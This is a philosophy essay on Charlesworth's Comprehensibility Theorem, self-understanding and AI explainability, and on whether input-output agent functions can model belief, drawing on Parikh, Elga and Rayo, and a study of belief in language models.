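Suppose that S goes into an endless loop whenever it receives a question. The hypothesis is easy to satisfy, because S obviously never makes a mistake. S′ runs S and waits forever, so A can prove that S′ never halts and that S will never report this. A's win is trivial, because S never answers any question.

Suppose that S says "halts" about every program. Then S is wrong about P exactly when P never halts. Part 1 therefore requires A, for every program, either to prove that it halts or to prove that it doesn't.

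If a program can list all the theorems of F, no agent can meet this demand. Otherwise we could settle any halting question by searching the list for a proof that S is right about the program or a proof that it is wrong. The answer would always be correct, since F proves no false sentences of arithmetic, but no program can solve the halting problem. A program can list the theorems of both Peano arithmetic and standard set theory.

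In the system that has every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom, an agent could meet the demand only by picking the true sentence every time, which no program can do.

Yet an opponent that always answers "halts" is very easy to beat. It answers "halts" about S′, so S′ runs forever, and a short proof in Peano arithmetic confirms this. The theorem doesn't cover this case in any ordinary system, because its hypothesis requires proofs about every program, although the argument uses only S′. Charlesworth notes that the theorem could require much less of A. If we keep only the requirements about S′, the theorem applies to this opponent too, but it then shows little more than that someone who knows S's answer about S′ can give the opposite one.

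In its original form, the hypothesis also limits how fallible S can be. If a program can list the theorems of F, and A can prove for every program whether S makes a mistake about it, then another program can correct all of S's mistakes. It waits for S to give a verdict, searches for a proof that the verdict is right or wrong, and reverses it if it is wrong. This program never errs, although it may still give no verdict in some cases. So S can make infinitely many mistakes, but only if a program can correct them all.

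### Understanding oneself and understanding AI

Charlesworth applies the theorem to the old instruction "know thyself". Suppose S reproduces A's answers. If A satisfied the hypothesis, A would give a correct answer about S′ and S would not. This is impossible because A and S give the same answers, so no agent can satisfy the hypothesis for a program that reproduces the agent's own answers.

Charlesworth turns this into a claim about understanding by adding a premise called Knuth's Thesis. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that a person doesn't really understand something until they have taught it to a computer. Charlesworth's version is that fully understanding a phenomenon requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. If no program simulates an agent, nobody can fully understand that agent. If a program does simulate the agent, the agent can't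 make all the required deductions about that program. Either way, the agent doesn't fully understand itself. Charlesworth takes no position in the 2014 article on whether the thesis is true.

The conclusion depends on which deductions we require. Knuth's remark was about writing an algorithm, and a person can write one without being able to prove, for every input, whether its output is correct. By the theorem's standard, nobody working in Peano arithmetic or set theory understands the program that always says "halts", even though anyone can describe exactly what it does. That standard is much too high for ordinary understanding, so failing to meet it in one's own case is not a special failure of self-knowledge.

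*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites the theorem to support the claim that some decisions of advanced AI have no fully accurate explanation that a human could completely understand. The paper quotes Charlesworth's conclusion that no agent can meet the challenge of self-comprehension, but omits the condition immediately before it, "if one is willing to assume a thesis due to Donald Knuth". It adds that a system that doesn't comprehend itself presumably couldn't explain itself.

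Without the condition, the theorem is about formal proofs and has no stated connection with understanding. Even with the condition, it is about an agent and a program that reproduces that agent, whereas Yampolskiy's claim is about people and a machine that differs from them. Under the theorem, an agent can still satisfy the hypothesis for many other programs, such as one that never answers.

The theorem would connect better with Yampolskiy's claim if an AI system correctly answered every halting question that people can answer. People couldn't then satisfy the theorem's hypothesis for that system, because they would have to answer correctly some question that it doesn't. This would cover systems superior to people as well as exact copies of them. However, no system that always gives a verdict can be that good, because anyone who can run it on the question about its own S′ can read the verdict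 and give the opposite answer. A system that sometimes gives no verdict might avoid this, but people would then fail only to prove, for every program, whether the system makes a mistake about it, and they might still understand why it turned down a particular loan.

Yampolskiy also uses loans as an example, in an argument that doesn't rely on Charlesworth's theorem. Suppose a neural network decides on mortgage applications by combining a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts leaves out the other 98, which also contributed. An explanation that includes all hundred facts and every weight in the network is accurate, but it is just a copy of the network and isn't much use to anyone. This difficulty gets worse as networks grow, but it doesn't rule out a helpful explanation between the two extremes.

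Yampolskiy also treats decisions as mathematical conjectures and explanations as proofs, and concludes from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem that some decisions have no explanation. But a program reaches a decision at the end of a finite run, and Peano arithmetic can prove what any finite run produces. The proof may be far too long for a person to read, but its length is not due to incompleteness.

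## What input and output leave out of belief

Charlesworth's theorems apply to anything with inputs and outputs, even a rock, so they can ignore distinctions that a theory of belief has to make. Charlesworth doesn't offer the agent function as a theory of belief, and says that the "nebulous concept" of awareness plays no part in the Comprehensibility Theorem. The function needs several additions before it can model what a fallible person believes, though it is appealing for that purpose because it avoids explosion so easily.

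### Two codes for one question

Suppose an agent answers "halts" to input 96 and "never halts" to input 192. In Charlesworth's coding, these inputs encode questions about the programs with codes 5 and 6. The agent has contradicted itself if 5 and 6 are two codes for one program that ignores its input, but both answers may be right if they are codes for different programs. The agent's input-output function is the same in both cases, so to find the contradiction we need a map from inputs to propositions that sends both inputs to the same proposition.

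This map can easily be too coarse or too fine. If propositions are sets of possible worlds and arithmetic holds in every world, all true answers to halting questions express the same proposition, so an agent with a single wrong answer contradicts all its right ones. If every code instead has its own proposition, no agent ever contradicts itself. A computer can check whether two codes differ only in the order of a program's states, so we could assign such codes the same proposition. But this grouping would still separate "Does 7 times 13 equal 91?" from "Does 91 have a divisor between 2 and 90?", and most people can see that a yes to the first requires a yes to the second.

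Parikh shows why it would not work to group instead the questions that people easily recognise as equivalent. Each sentence in a long chain may be obviously equivalent to the next, while the equivalence of the first and last is very hard to see. Yet if every neighbouring pair expresses the same proposition, the first and last must too. The grouping would also have to change from person to person, because people differ in what they find obvious. A chess champion, for example, may see twenty moves ahead in an endgame.

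Some theories make belief relative to a question, and treat a question as a division of the possible worlds by its answers. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal object in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief* with the example of Chip, whose debit card has the security code 107. We can ask Chip whether the code is one of 101, 103, 107 and so on, listing every three-digit prime, or we can ask whether it is a three-digit prime. The two questions divide the worlds in the same way, so these theories treat them alike. But Chip can answer the first by reading the list, while the second requires arithmetic.

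An agent function can model Chip, because the two questions are different inputs. It lacks only a record of what the questions have in common. The best fix is to keep the inputs separate, so that the agent can answer one and not the other, and to add a map that shows when two answers conflict.

Even a good map gives only the official meaning of an answer. Parikh points out that a deceiver works out whether φ is true in the same way as an honest person, then gives the opposite answer. If we know that someone plans to deceive us, we can take their answer "φ is false" as evidence that they believe φ. But a deceiver who believes φ and an honest person who believes ¬φ give the same answer, so the function doesn't distinguish them.

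### Fermat and Wiles

Fermat and Wiles gave the same verdict, that a program searching for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem never halts. A coin toss could also have produced this verdict. Charlesworth uses the comparison to explain why the model needs proofs as well as verdicts. Fermat's assertion corresponds to a list containing one sentence, while Wiles's proof, written out in a formal system, corresponds to an enormous list that ends in the same sentence. With proofs attached, the function has different values for the two men.

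This repair works well for identifying who proved the theorem, but it doesn't show why anyone believes it. A student who had memorised Wiles's proof without understanding it could produce the same list as Wiles. Charlesworth acknowledges a similar gap between answers and thinking. If a person has learned the Babylonian method for finding square roots, a program that follows the same method might reproduce all of the person's answers about square roots, even if no program could reproduce the person's reasoning in general.

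Wiles's history is awkward for the model. He announced a proof in 1993, but a reviewer found a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired in 1994. If the 1993 announcement counts as his official answer, the first-answer rule permanently records a correct verdict with a failed proof. Kempe's work on the four-colour theorem has the same kind of entry, even though Kempe never repaired his proof.

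Most reasons for belief aren't proofs. By 1990 computers had ruled out counterexamples to Fermat's theorem for every exponent up to more than 100,000. A person who believed the theorem partly because of this evidence and a person who had guessed would both have called it true without a proof. We could tell them apart by telling them that the computers had been faulty. The first person should become less confident, while the guesser has no reason to. So a model of reasons has to describe how an agent's answers would change given new information, as well as what the agent can write down to support them.

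### Changing one's mind

Parikh opens with a scene from Plato's *Meno*. Socrates asks a slave boy how long the sides of a square must be for its area to be 8, twice that of a square with sides of length 2. The boy says 4, which gives an area of 16, and then 3, which gives 9. He then realises that he doesn't know, and later agrees with Socrates that the diagonal of the original square has the right length. An agent function records only his first answer, 4, and so leaves out everything he learned.

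Kaplan and Schubert's belief machine can represent the whole conversation. In its initial state, ASK returns "yes" for "the side is 4", and Socrates's points move it to a state where ASK returns "no". Parikh distinguishes three ways to reach a new belief state: seeing something happen, hearing a sentence, and making a deduction. A deduction needs no new input, and two people in the same state may make different deductions. In a belief machine, however, the result of a hard deduction enters through TELL, like any other information.

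If we hold a belief machine in one state and ask it every question, we get an agent function. The machine is therefore a collection of agent functions, one for each state, with rules for moving between them. Charlesworth's protocol instead takes each answer from whatever state the agent is in when the question arrives. Suppose a mathematician says on Monday that the search for a divisor of 91 never halts. On Tuesday a friend mentions that 7 times 13 is 91. On Wednesday the mathematician receives the same question under another code and says that the search halts. The resulting function contains both answers, as it would if the mathematician had held both views all along, so we can't tell from the function whether the mathematician learned something or was inconsistent.

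We could avoid this by treating the agent's whole history of inputs as a single input. The function would then give the mathematician's answer after each possible history, with or without the friend's remark. But real histories almost never repeat, so each value would describe a single occasion. Describing the agent's state is more useful because it leaves out differences between histories that no longer matter. For example, if reading about 7 times 13 in a book would put the mathematician in the same state as hearing the friend's remark, their later answers would be the same too.

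### Predicting answers to new questions

If someone believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs, they surely believe that Fido is a dog. Kaplan and Schubert use this example to show that many logics that eliminate logical omniscience no longer predict such obvious conclusions. The agent function doesn't predict them either, because an agent that answers yes to the first two claims could answer yes or no to the third, or not answer at all. If an agent has answered ten out of twenty yes-or-no questions, there are 1,024 ways to answer the other ten, and each gives a legitimate agent function.

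Closure under logical consequence predicts that the person will say yes about Fido. It also predicts, wrongly, that mathematicians who accepted the usual axioms in October 2026 would have affirmed the Riemann hypothesis then, before Alpöge released the proof in November. But it correctly predicts many of the easy inferences that people make every day. If an agent gives one answer to each question, some function will fit those answers, so they can't count against the agent function. This helps Charlesworth's theorems cover every agent, but it makes the function useless for predicting what a particular person will say.

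Kipper and colleagues base their predictions on the algorithms that produce an agent's answers. Most people test whether a number is divisible by 6 partly by checking whether it is divisible by 2, so someone who believes that 294 is divisible by 6 will usually believe that it is divisible by 2. But a person who has memorised the multiples of 6 up to 294 may not. Both people say that 294 is divisible by 6, so we need to know their methods to predict whether they will also say that it is divisible by 2.

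Their definition of belief starts from decision problems, each with some options and a time limit. Roughly, an agent believes φ if, in all circumstances that are normal for φ, its algorithm avoids options that would be bad choices given φ. An option is a bad choice if some other option is at least as good in every case where the relevant information is correct, and better in some of them.

Suppose Chip wants to answer correctly and has ten seconds to say whether 107 is prime. He can work it out by dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7, which is enough because 11² is more than 107, but this takes him a minute. He will still be silent after ten seconds, when saying "yes" would have been better. If such questions are among the normal circumstances, Chip doesn't yet believe that 107 is prime, even though it is a necessary truth and he has a method that would establish it.

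The account's weak point is that context determines which circumstances are normal and what information is relevant. A modeller who chooses these after seeing the agent's answers can fit almost any set of answers. The account makes predictions only when there is independent evidence of the agent's method, such as written working.

Elga and Rayo's access tables offer another way to predict an agent's answers, by grouping situations in which the agent can use the same information. An agent function resembles an access table with a separate row for every question. Elga and Rayo want broader rows, but they don't require the rows to match parts of the brain. They imagine aliens with very different brains, and want to be able to say that two of them have the same information available for the same purpose.

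In their example, Jack can say where Beatrice Ogden lives but can't name the person in apartment 23-H. A list of his beliefs can't capture this. If the list includes the belief that Beatrice lives in 23-H, we predict that he can answer both questions, and if it doesn't, we predict that he can answer neither. An access table has a row for each question, so it can show that he can answer the first but not the second.

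A belief machine does less well here, because ASK accepts only complete sentences. It can return "yes" for "Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H", which Jack would recognise as true, but it cannot take the question "Who lives in 23-H?" However, TELL can describe what happens when Jack meets Beatrice on the stairs and she reminds him where she lives, whereas an access table needs an extra rule for how its rows change. A model of Jack could reasonably combine the two, with an ASK that accepts questions as well as sentences and a state that changes as he learns.

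### When a conflict calls for repair

Charlesworth's model has a standard of correctness, since every verdict on a halting question is true or false. But this standard doesn't determine what an agent should do about a conflict between its verdicts. Suppose an agent says "halts" under one code for the program that searches for a divisor of 91, and "never halts" under another. If it notices the conflict and changes the first answer to match the second, it becomes consistent but has two wrong answers instead of one.

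Consistency matters for a different reason than accuracy. An agent that has given two conflicting answers about whether 91 is prime can see that one must be wrong, even if it doesn't know which, and this gives it a reason to check the arithmetic. A function from inputs to outputs only lists the answers the agent gives, so it can't represent this reason.

Parikh explains why repair is needed by pointing to its benefits. In Parikh's example, Carol gives X a probability of 0.3, Y a probability of 0.3 and "X or Y" a probability of 0.8. A bookmaker can make a Dutch book against her, a set of bets on which she loses money whatever happens. Parikh stresses that Carol can have these probabilities, but that they are unwise.

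The same reasoning applies without a bookmaker. In another of Parikh's examples, someone drives a colleague to the airport for a two-week holiday, then arranges a meeting for three days later that the colleague must attend. The two actions rely on conflicting beliefs about where the colleague will be, and the person has good reason to resolve the conflict because otherwise the meeting will be wasted.

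But many conflicts never harm anyone, and looking for them takes effort. Elga and Rayo allow for this in their 2021 theory, where agents turn their attention to whatever they expect to be most useful. They conclude that rationality requires ordinary people to be logically competent and to think often in ways that make their states of mind more unified, but does not require logical omniscience. This standard seems sensible, since a pilot has more reason to look for conflicting beliefs about the fuel than the mathematician has to compare remarks about 91 made decades apart. A modeller who applies it has to know what agents want as well as what they believe.

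### Belief in what people do

Suppose two people leave their umbrellas at home. One expects sunshine and wants to stay dry, while the other expects rain and enjoys getting wet. If we code the choice "take the umbrella or leave it" as an input to an agent function, the output is the same for both people. So the function can include actions, but it doesn't separate what people believe from what they want. We could find out more by offering each a bet on the weather, since both presumably want to win money.

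*Sentences, Belief and Logical Omniscience, or What Does Deduction Tell Us?* (Parikh 2008) aims to model belief without presuppositions. Its 2007 draft distinguishes e-belief, which shows in choices, from i-belief, which shows in the use of sentences.

Let π(P) be the set of relevant possible worlds in which a plan P would work. An agent with plan P e-believes φ if φ is true in every world in π(P). For example, when a dog digs for a bone, its plan works only if there is a bone where it digs, so the dog e-believes that there is one. The word "relevant" excludes strange possibilities. Parikh reports that chickens tend to choose mercury over water, presumably because mercury looks more like water to them than water does. We should conclude only that they believe in going for a shiny liquid when thirsty, not that they believe mercury is good to drink.

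Within one plan, e-belief is closed under logical consequence, for the same reason as belief in Hintikka's model. Parikh remarks that, oddly enough, creatures without language do not lack logical omniscience. This result is very odd, because if the truths of arithmetic hold in every possible world, the dog e-believes all of them, including the Riemann hypothesis if it is true. E-belief is better read as a description of what must be true for the plan to succeed. That reading helps explain why the dog is digging there without attributing to it any opinion about prime numbers.

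Suppose the next step in someone's plan is "if φ, do α, and otherwise do β". If she does α, she i-believes φ. In Parikh's example, Lois Lane plans that if she sees Clark Kent, she will ask him whether he is coming to dinner. She then sees Superman, who is Clark Kent, on her balcony and doesn't ask, because she doesn't accept the sentence "I am seeing Clark Kent". Agents need not i-believe all the consequences of what they i-believe, though they often work out the easy ones when they need them.

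Charlesworth's function is closer to i-belief, since it gives answers to particular questions under particular codes. But i-belief also ties those answers to plans, such as answering a question truthfully or inviting Clark Kent to dinner. Parikh's account also explains why we attribute beliefs to people who aren't doing anything relevant. We say someone brushing their teeth believes the Earth goes round the Sun because they say so whenever asked, and we assume they would have said the same in between. A function that keeps only the first answer gives us no grounds for this assumption.

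### Do language models have beliefs?

Researchers can ask a language model about the same case many times, starting afresh each time so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. Smolin and Wilder (2026) used this method in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* to test whether a single degree of belief can predict a model's answers to differently worded questions.

They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result. Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision that depended on that likelihood.

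Smolin and Wilder assumed that each model's answers about a case depend on a single number z between 0 and 1, its degree of belief, and that a higher z makes a "yes" more likely for every decision. They estimated z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements.

For highly capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of answers in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. They accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers, and adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve them. An agent function for one model in one area would list 8,000 answers. This description needs only 500 values of z and a few dozen other numbers, and it also predicts answers that were not used to build it.

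Twelve of the decisions came in groups of three that were equivalent for an agent maximising its expected score. For example, one prompt was an instruction to act if the probability was above a third. Another was a bet that gained two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. In the third, missing the event lost twice as many points as a false alarm. Weaker models often required a higher degree of belief to take the bet than to act in the other two cases. This difference largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models that Smolin and Wilder compared in detail. Even in the weaker models, the answers varied systematically with z, so dependence on wording does not by itself show that a system has no beliefs.

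This is good evidence for belief as a predictive tool, but Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. The researchers also supplied some of what an agent function lacks, since they knew in advance that all 16 prompts concerned the same event and told the models what to aim for in many decisions. Each case involved only one unknown fact, so the experiment did not test whether a model combines several beliefs to draw a conclusion, as in the Fido example.

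In a further experiment, two models wrote reasoning about a case before estimating a probability. The researchers generated five pieces of reasoning for each case and asked for several estimates after each. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences in the reasoning. Answers also usually predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning. Two runs of one model can therefore reach different beliefs about the same patient, and a function that takes one answer from each run would combine those answers as if they came from a single believer.
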